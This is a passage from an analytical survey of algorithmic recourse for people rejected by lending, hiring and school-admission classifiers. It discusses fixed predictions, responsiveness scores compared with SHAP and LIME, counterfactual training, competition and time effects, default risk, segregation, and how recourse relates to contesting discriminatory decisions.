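3. Run the classifier on every stored result. If it accepts any of them, the person has recourse. If it accepts none, the prediction is fixed.

The rule linking age and credit history would exclude Maya's nearest counterfactual because it lengthened her history without making her older. If the solver stops early without finding an accepted result, the method cannot determine whether one exists. It can prove that a prediction cannot be changed only when features take discrete values, so a lender would first have to sort incomes into bands.

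The paper also proves that a low enough rate of mistaken rejections guarantees recourse. Suppose that 8% of the people who repaid their loans have records that Maya could reach. A classifier that rejects fewer than 8% of the people who repaid must accept at least one of those records, so Maya has recourse. Another applicant might be able to reach the records of only 1% of the people who repaid, and would have the same guarantee only if the classifier rejected fewer than 1% of them. Equal true positive rates can therefore guarantee recourse in one group and not in another.

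Fixed predictions were common in three lending datasets. On home-equity loan data, 22.2% of the people rejected by a logistic regression had no recourse, compared with 31.3% for a random forest and 22.3% for boosted trees. Cheon and colleagues report 53.1% for boosted trees on the same dataset, perhaps because they tuned the model differently. The random forest and the boosted trees in *Prediction without Preclusion* were about equally accurate, so a lender could have reduced the number of fixed predictions by choosing the boosted trees.

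Rules that treat each feature separately hide most of this. With only such rules, about 99% of the people rejected by the logistic regression on the home-equity data seemed to have recourse. The method of Ustun and colleagues gave 41.1% of them advice that broke at least one of the full rules. DiCE, which generates diverse counterfactuals, gave such advice to 42.1% of the people rejected by the boosted trees and found no recourse for another 21.1% who did have it.

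Even the full rules cover only limits that apply to everyone, so the single parent still counts as able to work 40 hours. *Prediction without Preclusion* therefore recommends using such an audit to flag harmful models, but never to certify that a model is safe. If people disagree about what is possible, the auditor can limit the audit to the rules everyone accepts and see whether fixed predictions remain. To assess fair opportunity, an auditor would also have to compare the numbers across groups.

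### Reasons without recourse

US lenders must give rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision, usually no more than four. According to Cheon and colleagues, lenders typically choose these reasons with SHAP or LIME, two methods that score features by how much each contributes to a prediction. But a feature can contribute a lot even if changing it would not help the applicant.

Cheon and colleagues instead score each feature by the share of permitted changes to it that would lead to acceptance:

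$$\mu_j(x) = \Pr\left(f(x + a) \ge \tau \mid a \in A_j(x)\right)$$

$A_j(x)$ is the set of actions that change feature $j$, along with anything that changes as a result. In the paper's example, a 24-year-old with three loans and no guarantor could cut the number of loans to two, one or none. The classifier would accept her with two or none but reject her with one. Two of the three changes work, so the number of loans scores 2/3. Finding a guarantor always works and scores 1, while age scores 0.

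On the home-equity data, 41.0% of the people rejected by the logistic regression could reverse the decision by changing one feature, 36.8% needed to change at least two together, and 22.2% had no recourse. In 77.3% of the SHAP explanations and 92.7% of the LIME explanations, no listed feature would have reversed the decision on its own. Most people had no such feature to list. Among the 41.0% who did, SHAP listed one for about 55% and LIME for about 18%.

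Removing immutable features from the lists reduced the share of SHAP explanations with no useful feature only from 77.3% to 70.3%. Changing a feature that people can generally change may still not help a particular applicant.

Naming a useful feature can still mislead applicants if the lender doesn't say which way or how far to change it. In a model trained on the Give Me Some Credit data, Cheon and colleagues found an applicant with a monthly income of 4,100 who could get a loan by changing her income only if it fell by at least 581. Barocas and colleagues thought it unrealistic that a credit model would reward people for earning less. Another applicant, who was using 99% of his available credit, would be accepted if he cut this to 66% but not if he cut it to 55%. These models come from experiments, and a lender could prevent such reversals by requiring the score to move in only one direction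 as a feature increases.

The responsiveness score differs from a person's chance of success because it counts every permitted value equally, so a large raise that nobody will offer carries the same weight as a small one. The score is also an upper bound because it accounts only for limits that apply to everyone. For example, the single parent's working hours could have a score of 1 even though she can't work any more hours.

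For people who cannot change their prediction, Cheon and colleagues suggest withholding the explanation and notifying the developer or a regulator. This would avoid giving them false hope, but it could deprive them of grounds for a complaint. Barocas and colleagues point out that an explanation limited to the easiest changes might conceal that a decision depended largely on race. A lender could avoid both problems by listing the factors that counted against an applicant separately from those the applicant could usefully change.

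### Asking people what is feasible

There is little evidence on how hard people actually find recourse. One reason, according to *Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022), is that a realistic test needs participants who feel that a machine has treated them unfairly in a decision about their own lives. Studies have mostly used imaginary cases instead. In a study by Yadav and colleagues, judges who put themselves in the place of simulated users found 60% of the cost-based method's recommendations reasonable, compared with 33% for the method of Ustun and colleagues.

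People seem able to judge actionability consistently. *An Actionability Assessment Tool for Explainable AI* (2024) developed a questionnaire for rating how actionable an explanation is, and the ratings agreed with the choices of separate participants who compared explanations in pairs. Most automated measures matched people's ratings poorly in the study by Liedeker and colleagues, so a questionnaire like this may be a better check on advice than distance.

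Some evidence also suggests that people like to explore alternatives. *GAM Coach* (2023) tested an interactive tool for loan applicants on 41 US crowdworkers. Participants liked controlling the advice with what-if questions, according to *Exploiting Preference Elicitation in Interactive and User-centered Algorithmic Recourse* (2024), but counterintuitive plans sometimes confused them. That paper proposes guiding people through questions about their preferences instead of leaving them to explore. Neither design establishes how many options people want, and 41 people are too few to show whether the same plan feels harder to single parents than to everyone else.

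A lender could ask each applicant which changes they can make. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) lets people rule out changes to some features and mark others as less preferred, and examines how this affects judgements of fairness. It still reports cost as distance. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) notes that cost functions usually stay fixed once a system is in use, so they aren't updated when people find the advice impractical.

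To give advice that respects people's circumstances, a lender may need to ask about their health, families and plans, which invades their privacy. Barocas and colleagues call this the autonomy paradox. The single parent would have to tell the bank about her children, and the bank has no general duty to use that information in her interest. Barocas and colleagues suggest considering a legal duty like the one lawyers owe their clients. An interactive tool intrudes less, because she can reject "work more hours" without explaining why, but it makes the model easier to reconstruct.

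### Training models to rely less on immutable features

A different model might help people who can't change their predictions, whatever advice they get. *Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) generates counterfactuals during training and uses them to make the model less sensitive to features that people can't change.

The program pairs each counterfactual $x'$ with a real person $x^+$ who had the favourable outcome, and penalises the model for scoring the counterfactual higher than the real person. For a model that adds up weighted features, the penalty is

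$$\sum_k w_k \,(x'_k - x^+_k)$$

If the real people earn more than the counterfactuals, training can reduce the penalty by giving income more weight. To protect an immutable feature such as age, the program copies the counterfactual's age into the real person's record. The term for age is then zero, so the penalty does not encourage a larger weight on age, and age comes to matter less than the other features. The method also uses unfinished counterfactuals to make the model less sensitive to tiny changes in its inputs.

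Altmeyer and colleagues prove that this works for linear classifiers under certain conditions. The features must follow bell curves with the same spread for every outcome, they must be unrelated to one another once the outcome is known, and at least one changeable feature must help predict the outcome. Real data often violate the second condition. For example, older people tend to have longer credit histories.

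The experiments used small neural networks. The distance people had to move fell by an average of 18% across nine datasets, but four of these were simulated and one contained handwritten digits. These are the results for the other four, with age protected:

| Dataset | Change in distance | Sensitivity to age, ordinary and new | Counterfactual found, ordinary and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| California housing | −44% | 0.05 and 0.04 | 100% and 100% |
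| Give Me Some Credit | −66% | 0.16 and 0.71 | 100% and 97% |
| Adult | −4% (within the margin of error) | 0.74 and 0.48 | 99% and 70% |
| Taiwanese credit cards | +18% | 0.20 and 0.00 | 100% and 74% |

Reducing a model's reliance on age did not reliably make recourse easier. On the Taiwanese data, the model stopped using age, yet the required changes became larger. On Give Me Some Credit, the required changes became much smaller, although the model's measured sensitivity to age more than quadrupled. The clearest success was on the California housing data, where the records describe districts and age refers to the age of the houses.

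Like mean recourse cost, these distances leave out anyone for whom the search found no counterfactual, so the last column matters too. On Adult, the search failed for 30% of people after the new training, up from 1%. Altmeyer and colleagues note that a longer search would find more counterfactuals, and that some of the lost ones were implausible anyway.

Proxies are another problem. If Maya's bank protected age, training might shift weight onto the length of credit history, which the bank might leave unprotected because people can increase it. But credit history carries much of the same information as age, and it also indicates who arrived in the country recently. Since nobody can add more than one year of history per year, the bank would make recourse harder for newcomers even as it relied less on age.

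Altmeyer and colleagues acknowledge that proxies can undo the protection. They also warn that a lender could shift a model towards features that some groups find harder to change, such as education and type of employer in the Adult data. The lender supplies one list of immutable features for the whole population, so it can't mark a degree as unattainable for only some applicants.

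## What happens after people act on the advice

A valid counterfactual describes what the classifier would accept today, but the person who follows it comes back months or years later. By then other applicants may have improved, prices may have risen and the lender may have a new model. Organisations regularly update their models, as Rawal, Kamar and Lakkaraju point out in *Algorithmic Recourse in the Wild*. Someone who gets the loan may still be unable to repay it.

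### Competing for a fixed number of places

Bell and colleagues imagine two pupils, Anne and Dawn, whom a gifted programme turns down. Their advice is to reach the cut-off as it stood when they applied. Both improve a great deal, but only Anne gets in. Because the number of places is fixed, the cut-off rises when enough other pupils improve, so a pupil can do everything the advice asked and still be rejected.

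Bell and colleagues propose two measures that take repeated attempts into account. Effort-to-recourse is a group's average total effort per successful person:

$$\mathrm{ETR}_t(P) = \frac{1}{|D_t(P)|}\sum_{x \in D_t(P)} \sum_{i<t} c(x_i, x_{i+1})$$

Here $D_t(P)$ contains the members of group $P$ whom the programme first rejected and later accepted, $x_i$ is a person's features at step $i$, and $c$ is the effort required for the change in that step. Time-to-recourse is the average number of steps from a person's first rejection to their acceptance. The groups are compared by the ratio of the disadvantaged group's effort to the other group's, and by how many more steps the disadvantaged group waits. For example, if Anne gains 5 points and gets in after one step, while Dawn, who is in the disadvantaged group, gains 10 points in each of four steps before she gets in, the effort ratio is 40/5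 = 8 and Dawn waits three more steps than Anne.

Neither measure includes people who never get in. If Dawn gave up after her third failure, neither average would include her. Bell and colleagues say that also counting wasted effort did not change their findings, but those findings come from a simulation.

The simulation starts with 1,000 agents from two groups and offers 100 places at each step. An agent's score is the average of two features. Accepted agents leave, rejected ones get advice and may improve by a random amount, and 100 newcomers arrive, half from each group. Recourse can therefore change which agents miss out at each step, but the number is always 900. High scorers have the same average in both groups, but the rest of the disadvantaged group start up to three standard deviations lower than their counterparts. Each run lasts 20 steps, and the results are averages over 100 runs.

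Bell and colleagues also tested a remedy that ranks each group separately and gives it places in proportion to its size. This follows Roemer's view that effort is comparable only among people with the same circumstances. The table shows the results for the largest gap in starting scores.

| Typical effort per step | Selection | Effort ratio | Extra wait of disadvantaged group, in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
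| Equal | One ranking | 1.64 | 1.57 |
| Equal | Within groups | 1.21 | 0.04 |
| Advantaged group's is double | One ranking | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| Advantaged group's is double | Within groups | 0.98 | −0.03 |
| Disadvantaged group's is double | One ranking | 1.61 | −0.17 |
| Disadvantaged group's is double | Within groups | 1.67 | −0.05 |

With one ranking and equal effort per step, successful members of the disadvantaged group spend 64% more effort in total and wait about a step and a half longer. Doubling their effort per step brings their wait level with the other group's, but their total effort stays about 60% higher because they have further to go.

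The two measures can conflict. When the advantaged group works twice as hard, the effort ratio looks better than under equal effort, but the disadvantaged group's extra wait is longest.

Selecting within groups almost removes the difference in waiting time in all three cases. Its effect on effort depends on which group works harder. Bell and colleagues describe a slight improvement even when the disadvantaged group works harder. In their results for that case, however, the effort ratio rises at every starting gap, and with no gap it rises from 1.06 to 1.37. A likely reason is that hard-working people now compete mainly with one another, which raises their group's cut-off.

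Acceptance rates were close to equal in the two groups before this remedy, so the original selection would have passed a test of statistical parity. But parity can't have held at every step, because if each group had already supplied 50 of the best 100, choosing the best 50 from each would have changed nothing.

Within-group selection can also reduce a programme's performance. Suppose a programme has four places, and applicants from one group score 90, 85, 80 and 70 while those from the other score 88, 72, 65 and 60. A single ranking admits the applicants who scored 90, 88, 85 and 80. Taking the best two from each group replaces the applicant who scored 80 with one who scored 72. If scores predict performance equally well in both groups, the programme does slightly worse. But if the lower scorer improved more to reach 72, the score may understate what that applicant can do. Bell and colleagues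 acknowledge the loss of utility but do not measure it, so a school can't use their results to estimate how much it would lose.

They compared their remedy with one that adds counterfactuals to the training data and retrains the classifier. Retraining cut the effort ratio from 1.64 to 1.24 but lengthened the extra wait from 1.57 steps to 2.48. They suspect that the new classifier requires less effort from people, so more of them cross its decision boundary and competition increases. Using both remedies together brought the ratio to 1.06 and the extra wait to 0.02 steps.

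A third remedy, Gupta's method, went badly wrong. It equalises the groups' average distances from the decision boundary, but it gradually rotated the boundary as the simulation retrained the classifier. In one run, agents at first had to raise a feature to be accepted, but by step 15 they had to lower both features. The method's penalty may be the reason. With a straight boundary, the gap it penalises stays the same if every weight in the classifier changes sign, so the penalty is the same whether the classifier rewards good marks or bad ones. Only the accuracy term in training keeps the direction right. Bell and colleagues ran this method just ten times per setting, and some of their average effort ratios were negative, so the figures mean little.

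### Advice that expires

Even without competition for places, advice can stop working before the person has finished following it. In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse*, De Toni, Teso and colleagues (2024) study a classifier that stays the same while people's circumstances change, for example because of inflation. Suppose an applicant is 3 points short and spends a year gaining them, but rising rents lower her score by 2 points over the same year, so she is still 2 points short when she reapplies. Asking for new advice doesn't solve the problem, because that advice will also take time to follow.

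If the process that produces people's features is stable over time, the best advice today for a group of similar people remains the best advice later. If the process changes, that advice can fail. One common precaution is to add a safety margin, such as telling someone to raise their income by $1,000 when $100 would be enough. De Toni and colleagues prove that for any fixed margin, there is some trend and some delay that will make it insufficient. They also prove that nobody can work out the ideal action for a particular individual in advance unless the future contains no randomness.

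Their own method replaces the fixed margin with a forecast:

1. Learn from past data how people's features change, and simulate many versions of the person at the time they would finish the action.
2. Find the simulated version for whom the current recommendation works least well.
3. Adjust the recommendation to work for that version while keeping its cost low, and repeat.

The new method was tested on three datasets with artificial trends added. On the loan data, the best existing method gave advice that worked for 92% of people at step 50, compared with 82% for the new method. By step 100, the best existing method had fallen to 39% and the new one to 72%. One version of individual causal recourse fell from 86% to 7%.

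The 72% is an average over ten runs with a standard deviation of 41 points, so the method must have failed for most people in some runs. Planning for the future also helps only if the forecast is good. On criminal-justice data, the forecast underestimated the trend, and by step 100 an older method did better, at 87% against 78%.

A rising threshold does the most harm to people who improve slowly, though De Toni and colleagues do not compare groups. Suppose two applicants are each 10 points short, and the first can gain 5 points a year while the second can gain 2. With a fixed threshold, the first needs two years and the second needs five. If the threshold rises by 1 point a year, the first needs three years and the second needs ten, so the difference between them grows from three years to seven. If it rises by 2 points a year, the second applicant never reaches it. An audit that measured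 only their distances from the threshold on the day of rejection would show no difference between them.

### Raising a score without becoming qualified

Some actions change the prediction but not the real outcome. In *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)*, König, Freiesleben and Grosse-Wentrup (2022) imagine a hospital that uses symptoms to predict which visitors have Covid. A visitor who takes cough drops may be let in but is just as infectious. König and colleagues call a favourable prediction "acceptance" and a favourable change in the real outcome "improvement".

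*The Role of Causality in Algorithmic Recourse* (2026) models an action $a$ as changing a person's features from $x$ to $x + G_x^\top a$ and their outcome from $y$ to $y + G_y^\top a$, where $G_x$ and $G_y$ describe the action's effects on features and outcome. Taking cough drops changes the features but not the outcome, so $G_y^\top a = 0$.

Ordinary recourse methods consider only how the classifier will respond, so they will recommend masking a problem, like taking cough drops to hide an illness, if that is the easiest way to get accepted. A lender or employer that promises to honour such advice commits itself to decisions it knows are wrong. Without that promise, people may put in the effort and then find that a new model no longer rewards it.

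König and colleagues look instead for the cheapest action that gives a person at least a chosen probability $\gamma$ of real improvement. They can then put a lower limit on the chance of acceptance, $\eta$. Suppose the classifier accepts anyone whose predicted probability of a good outcome exceeds $t$, and its predictions after the action average $\gamma$, as they should if they are accurate. Accepted people score at most 1 and rejected people at most $t$, so

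$$\gamma \le \eta + (1-\eta)\,t \quad\Rightarrow\quad \eta \ge \frac{\gamma - t}{1 - t}$$

If 95% of the people who act on the advice would be able to repay ($\gamma = 0.95$) and the classifier accepts people who score above 0.5, at least 90% of those who act will be accepted. If a cautious lender sets the threshold at 0.9, the guaranteed minimum falls to 50%, even though 95% would still be able to repay.

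The experiments used four simulated or partly simulated datasets, with 200 people in each of ten runs. In one, an employer predicts programming skill from causes such as a degree and from signs such as the number of contributions on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The advice from ordinary counterfactuals and causal recourse was always to work on the GitHub profile, whereas the new method's advice was to get a degree or gain experience. In the three datasets where people could benefit from gaming the classifier, almost nobody really improved by following the older methods' advice.

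König and colleagues also trained other models on the same data to similar accuracy. These models were unlikely to accept people who had followed the older advice, but they accepted people who had followed the improvement-based advice at nearly the same rate as the original model. The improvement-based advice took more effort to follow, however, since earning a degree is more work than making a profile busier. All of these results assume that the adviser knows the correct causal model.

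Requiring improvement could therefore widen a gap between groups in how hard recourse is, for example if one group finds it much harder to pay for a degree. It also makes little sense for people who are already qualified. If Maya would repay her loan today, her bank has made a mistake, and an action that only raises her score corrects it. König and colleagues accept that gaming may be justified when a classifier's task is morally questionable, and they suggest giving separate explanations to people who want to contest a decision.

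### When accepted people default

Fokkema, Garreau and van Erven (2023) prove in *The Risks of Recourse in Binary Classification* that giving recourse to people rejected by the most accurate possible classifier makes its decisions less accurate overall. This holds even when the people who follow the advice really do become better risks.

In one example, half of a population would repay a loan and half would not, and the features of each half follow a bell curve. The best classifier accepts half of the people and is wrong about 12% of the time. Everyone it rejected then moves to the decision boundary, where a person is as likely to repay as to default.

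| | Before recourse | After recourse |
|---|---|---|
| People accepted | 50% | 100% |
| Chance that an originally rejected person would repay | 12% | 50% |
| People who would repay, out of everyone | 50% | 69% |
| Wrong decisions | 12% | 31% |

Fokkema and colleagues call recourse harmful in this case because the error rate rises. But the table also shows that many more people have become able to repay. Correctly rejecting someone with a 12% chance of repaying counts fully towards the bank's accuracy, while helping that person reach 50% doesn't count at all. The finding is a good reason for lenders to worry about recourse that stops exactly at the boundary, but a weaker reason to think that applicants are worse off.

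The result also depends on where the boundary is. The proof treats a bad loan and a wrongful rejection as equally bad, so the best classifier accepts anyone more likely than not to repay. A bank that loses nine times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan would require a 90% chance of repayment. Only one in ten people right at that threshold would default, though the bank would just break even on them.

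A bank that expects people to follow its advice can also raise the threshold in advance. Suppose it accepts applicants at 60 points, and everyone can gain up to 10. If it raises the threshold to 70, the same people can get loans as before, but those who started below 70 must now do extra work first. If that work makes them more likely to repay, the bank has fewer defaults. If it only changes their scores, the effort is wasted. Either way, recourse doesn't get a loan for anyone who would otherwise have missed out, and an auditor who only tested whether the published advice worked would not notice.

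Experiments with real data mostly agreed with the theory. On census data, recourse with the nearest-counterfactual method of Wachter and colleagues raised the error rate of a logistic regression from 21% to 30%, but lowered the error rate of boosted trees from 15% to 5%. Fokkema and colleagues estimated these figures with another model, because nobody knows how the people in the data would have fared after changing.

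A fair chance of getting a loan is often not worth having if the borrower then defaults, because they may end up with a worse credit record and more debt than if the bank had said no. Measures such as equal effectiveness don't capture this because they are based only on acceptance. Suppose 80% of the rejected members of two groups obtain loans through recourse, but 10% of those borrowers default in one group and 40% in the other. The groups have the same success rate, yet 72% of the rejected members of the first group and only 48% of those in the second get a loan they can repay.

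An audit should therefore report repayment as well as acceptance. A lender need not turn away everyone who might default, though. Someone with a 50% chance of repaying may reasonably want to take the risk if the loan pays for the car they need for work. Failing on a gifted programme also usually harms a pupil much less than defaulting harms a borrower.

### When groups take different routes

Advice can also change how groups compare once many people have followed it. *On the Impact of Algorithmic Recourse on Social Segregation* (Gao and Lakkaraju, 2023) gives the example of a lender that tells men to raise their credit scores and women to get more education. Each piece of advice may suit the people who receive it, but if everyone follows it, the accepted men and women will have very different qualifications. A recession that makes credit scores harder to raise will then shut out mainly men.

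Gao and Lakkaraju call this segregation and measure it with methods from research on residential neighbourhoods, as *On the Long-term Impact of Algorithmic Decision Policies* (2019) did earlier. They look at how close people's features are rather than where people live. Their simplest index adds up average distances between men and women and subtracts the average distance among men. In a small invented population, the index starts at 2.90 and rises to 3.23 if rejected people move to their nearest counterfactuals, or to 3.42 if they move to the nearest realistic profile for their own group.

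They propose recommending profiles that are common among accepted members of both groups, which lowers the index to 2.35. Yetukuri and colleagues propose nearly the opposite, which is to steer people towards accepted members of their own group. Profiles shared by both groups reflect each group's circumstances less closely, so the advice may be harder to follow.

One measure used on the real data is the share of minority members whose closest neighbours, by features, are mostly from the minority too. On German credit data, with groups defined by sex, this share rose from 0.049 to 0.080 under nearest counterfactuals. It fell to 0.045 under one version of the remedy and 0.010 under another, though the second version often found no counterfactual at all. On the Give Me Some Credit data, with groups defined by age, the share hardly changed from 0.341 under any method. On both datasets, the remedy's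 advice required people to move between two and four times as far as the nearest counterfactuals did.

That is a heavy burden to impose to prevent segregation that may do no harm. Gao and Lakkaraju accept that segregation can result from specialisation, when groups choose to invest in different qualifications. They also base their figures on the assumption that everyone follows the advice and that all of it is feasible, which they describe as the worst case for segregation.

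*Algorithmic recourse in sequential decision-making for long-term fairness* (Gumucio and Zhang, 2026) presents SCARF, a framework meant to manage such effects over time. SCARF does not change the classifier. It plans a series of changes for each person, within one budget for the whole population. One component predicts how people's features will develop, another works out the causal effects of each change, and a third learns to produce the plans. Training rewards plans that raise people's chances of acceptance, keep the groups' acceptance rates similar at each step and bring their features closer together.

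The tests used an invented population and a simulation built from Taiwanese credit-card records. A classifier that enforced equal acceptance rates did well at first, but the differences between the groups' features then grew quickly. With SCARF, those differences shrank. Its gap in acceptance rates started somewhat larger than the other classifier's but was close to it by the end. A larger budget narrowed both gaps. On the invented data, SCARF's accuracy averaged 0.86 over ten steps, compared with 0.84 for a classifier trained for equal improvability, a difference well within the margin of error.

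Gumucio and Zhang also prove that, under certain assumptions, spreading help over several steps is at least as good as saving it all for the last step. This is a weak test because the proof doesn't cover giving all the help at the start, which might be best for someone with a long course to finish. They present SCARF as a framework for studying these trade-offs and don't claim that its plans are the best possible.

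### The missing records of real recourse

All of these studies had to invent some of what happens after a rejection. Bell and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they knew of no public dataset of real recourse, and that even the standard example, a bank telling a rejected applicant how to get a loan, did not seem to exist outside research papers. The closest they found were the reason codes that US lenders send to rejected applicants. An applicant can learn from one of these codes that they have too many bank cards with high balances, but not how many would be acceptable or how far the balances would have to fall.

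Researchers still seem to lack data on what happens after people act on the advice. De Toni and colleagues describe suitable data as unavailable or very hard to obtain, although banks do hold records of people who were refused and later applied again. In February 2026, Gumucio and Zhang had to generate the histories they used because the standard fairness datasets do not follow the same people over time.

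A useful dataset would record what advice each person received, how they responded, whether they applied again and, if they got a loan, whether they repaid it. It would also need to include what De Toni and colleagues call "scarred borrowers", who stop applying because they expect another refusal. A bank's records of repeat applications would omit these people, so if they are more common in one group, even good bank data would make that group's chances look better than they are. A European rule lets approved researchers use data from large online platforms, with privacy safeguards, and De Toni and colleagues suggest extending it to fields such as lending.

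## Correcting decisions and changing conditions instead of advising the rejected

Recourse leaves the decision as it is and gives the rejected person work to do. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) call this misleading when the decision is morally problematic. Advice to earn more or clear a debt implies that the applicant had a shortcoming to fix, when the fault may lie with the bank's model or with conditions the applicant did not create.

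### Who should do the changing

Suppose Maya would repay her loan, so the bank was wrong to reject her. Kenji, from an example by Huang and Grote, would have got a job if he had one more year of experience, but he would also have got it if he were white. Rosa, an invented third applicant, left a badly funded school without qualifications, and she would default on a loan because her wages are too low to cover the repayments.

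| Applicant | Cause of the rejection | Remedy | Who should provide it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maya | The model underestimated her | A review that takes in new evidence | The bank |
| Kenji | His race counted against him | A new decision that ignores race | The employer |
| Rosa | She cannot yet afford the loan | A manageable route to qualifying, with help where her circumstances make it harder | The bank in part, and whoever can change those circumstances |

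Any work Maya does to raise her score is the result of the bank's mistake, which is why social burden counts only the effort that recourse requires of qualified people. The bank can't promise to make no mistakes, but it owes her a chance to submit evidence the model lacks, such as a record of rent payments, to a staff member with the authority to act on it.

If Kenji follows the recourse advice, he will work a year longer than a white applicant with the same record, and the employer will go on using race. The employer owes him a new decision whether or not he would have been good at the job, because his complaint is that the employer used race, not that the decision was inaccurate.

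The lender's decision about Rosa was correct, so recourse is the right thing to offer her. She can still complain that she has to overcome a disadvantage she did not cause. The lender may not have caused it either. If earlier lenders pushed her into default with very high interest rates, the industry owes her part of the remedy. If her school caused the disadvantage, the duty falls mainly on the government that funded the school.

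Applicants like Maya, Kenji and Rosa rarely know which of these positions they are in, because they see only a rejection. They also have good reason to pursue more than one remedy. Maya could start repaying her card while she disputes the decision, in case the dispute fails. Huang and Grote think recourse and contestation are complementary and neither can replace the other.

### Challenging a decision

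Huang and Grote define contestability as providing information that a person can use as grounds for demanding that a decision be revoked. They count a review, a correction or a rerun as revocation. The information has to show a possibility of error serious enough to start a review, but it doesn't have to prove that the decision was wrong.

Recourse assumes a cooperative relationship, in which the applicant accepts that the decision was sound and trusts the advice. A challenge is adversarial because the applicant suspects an error that the institution may not want found. An error could damage public trust in the institution or lead to a lawsuit.

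One of their examples is the real case of Kyle Behm, who has bipolar disorder. Employers turned him down for low-skill service jobs after he took personality tests, and a discrimination lawsuit followed. He needed the counterfactual that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he also had to show that his illness had lowered the result and had little bearing on the work. Behm had reports from previous jobs showing that he performed well. Another applicant with the same result and counterfactual might not have a case because they lack such reports.

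Offered as recourse, the same counterfactual would amount to advising Behm to do better on the personality test. To do so, he would have had to learn to hide the effects of an illness that did not affect his work.

Kenji's case shows why the usual search for a counterfactual is poorly suited to challenging decisions. The search returns the smallest change, which for him is another year of experience. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on the counterfactual about race even though it is not the smallest. The size of a change depends on a disputable measure of similarity, which has no bearing on his complaint. In their view, a counterfactual supports a challenge if it changes something the decision-maker had no right to consider and the effect on the outcome is robust enough to justify a review.

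People cannot easily change most of the features that a decision-maker has no right to consider, such as race, gender and age, but recourse needs features that they can change. Huang and Grote conclude that one counterfactual can't be expected to serve both purposes.

That conclusion is sound for discrimination but too strong for other complaints. In another of their examples, a bank's automated system denies Aisha a mortgage because her debts are too high relative to her income. If the bank tells her what ratio would have qualified, and she calculates that hers is already lower, she has found an error in her record. Because people can change their debt ratio, an ordinary recourse letter might have revealed the mistake.

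A hospital's model predicts that Yaojun, a vegan, is at high risk of chronic fatigue, and that he would not be if he ate meat. The model has learned that vegan diets are often low in iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. The counterfactual is bad advice for him, but it is good evidence that the prediction may be wrong. Even if the model is right about 95% of people, he has reason to think he is among the other 5%. To see this, he needs to know how diet, iron and his illness are related, which most patients could not work out from a one-line explanation.

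### What an actionable list leaves out

Most recourse methods hold protected traits fixed, which removes evidence that those traits affected a decision. Suppose an employer's score adds 4 points for each year of experience, 3 for a certificate and 5 for being white, and the threshold is 60. Kenji, who is not white, has 57 points. A method that holds race fixed gives him two options, working another year or getting the certificate. Both are valid and actionable, and they are different enough to give him a choice, but they don't show that he would have passed if he were white.

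The list can also pass a test of fairness between groups. If the rejected white applicants also have 57 points, both actions work for everyone in both groups, so the employer achieves equal effectiveness and equal choice for recourse. Yet a white applicant with Kenji's record would have had 62 points and an interview. The measures don't capture this because they compare only rejected applicants.

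Such a filter would also have hidden the role of race in Wachter and colleagues' law-school model. An institution could avoid this by generating a second set of counterfactuals that vary the traits it should not have considered.

The second set can miss indirect discrimination. If a model doesn't use race as an input, changing only race never changes the decision, even if the model relies heavily on postcodes in a segregated city. Huang and Grote mention indirect discrimination but focus on single decisions. To detect it, an auditor would have to compare outcomes across many people or use a causal model to work out which other features would have differed along with race.

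Testing for direct discrimination can also take many counterfactuals. Suppose a Black woman has 50 points and needs 60, and the model adds 6 points for being white and 6 for being a man. Changing either trait alone leaves her at 56, so each test suggests that the trait did not affect the decision. Changing both takes her to 62. Two such traits give three combinations to test, five give 31 and ten give 1,023, even if each trait has only two values.

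An institution that chooses which counterfactuals to release can pick the ones that suit it. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting applicants put their own questions to the model. Behm could ask about the personality test and then about race, instead of being told that a doctorate would have got him the job. The institution would have to limit the number of questions to protect its model and other people's private information. Applicants might waste their questions, so Huang and Grote suggest providing case workers who know the law and the model to help them decide what to ask.

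This would shift some power to applicants, but it does not fully answer the objection to recourse. Applicants still have to find the error themselves, and they may have no spare time and no idea what to look for. The chance to challenge a decision could be as unequal as the chance to change one, especially if better-off applicants can hire their own experts. Huang and Grote acknowledge the cost of case workers but leave open how much is reasonable.

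Institutions should find their own errors when they can. Huang and Grote make this point about Aisha, whose bank could have asked her to confirm that her record was correct and up to date. That would catch every error in the record, while a counterfactual reveals an error only if it involves the feature that was recorded incorrectly. An employer could likewise run every combination of protected traits through its model before using it, so that applicants would not have to guess which one mattered.

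### Changing the conditions

None of this helps Rosa, whose rejection was correct. For cases like hers, von Kügelgen and colleagues propose "societal interventions", which change people's circumstances without changing the classifier, such as subsidies or tax breaks for a particular group.

They illustrate the idea with their error-free credit-card bank, whose rejected customers need an average raise of 1.6 in one group and 0.8 in the other. A member of the group with the wider spread has an income of $2U$, where $U$ is a hidden variable that follows a standard bell curve. With a subsidy, the income becomes

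$$X = 2U + s \cdot T \cdot \mathbb{1}[U < t]$$

Here $s$ is the size of the subsidy and $t$ is the cut-off for receiving it. $T$ is 1 for a randomly chosen share $p$ of the group and 0 for the rest. The last factor is 1 if $U$ is below the cut-off and 0 otherwise. A share below 100% makes sense when the budget is too small to give everyone a useful amount. The subsidy can be at most $-2t$, so that it never lifts anyone above zero or changes any of the bank's decisions.

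In the main example, $p = 1$, $t = -0.75$ and $s = 1.5$, so everybody in the group with an income below −1.5 receives 1.5. That is about 45% of the group's rejected members, so their average shortfall drops by 0.45 × 1.5 = 0.68, from 1.60 to 0.92. The gap between the groups shrinks from 0.80 to 0.12, and no subsidy of this form can reduce it further. Von Kügelgen and colleagues slightly overstate this result when they describe the effort required as the same for both groups afterwards.

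The rule can also move poorer members of the group ahead of richer ones. Someone with an income of −1.6 moves up to −0.1, while someone at −1.4 gets nothing and is now much further from a card. Paying each rejected member half of their shortfall would keep everyone in order and close the gap completely, but it would cost 0.80 per rejected person instead of 0.68.

Von Kügelgen and colleagues choose between subsidies by comparing the total paid out with the reduction in the gap. That comparison can't distinguish between subsidies in this example, because nobody crosses the threshold and the average shortfall always falls by the amount paid per rejected person. Giving 0.5 to the poorest 40% of the group costs the same as giving 3 to the poorest 7%, and both reduce the average by 0.40. Anyone who gives priority to the worst off would prefer the second.

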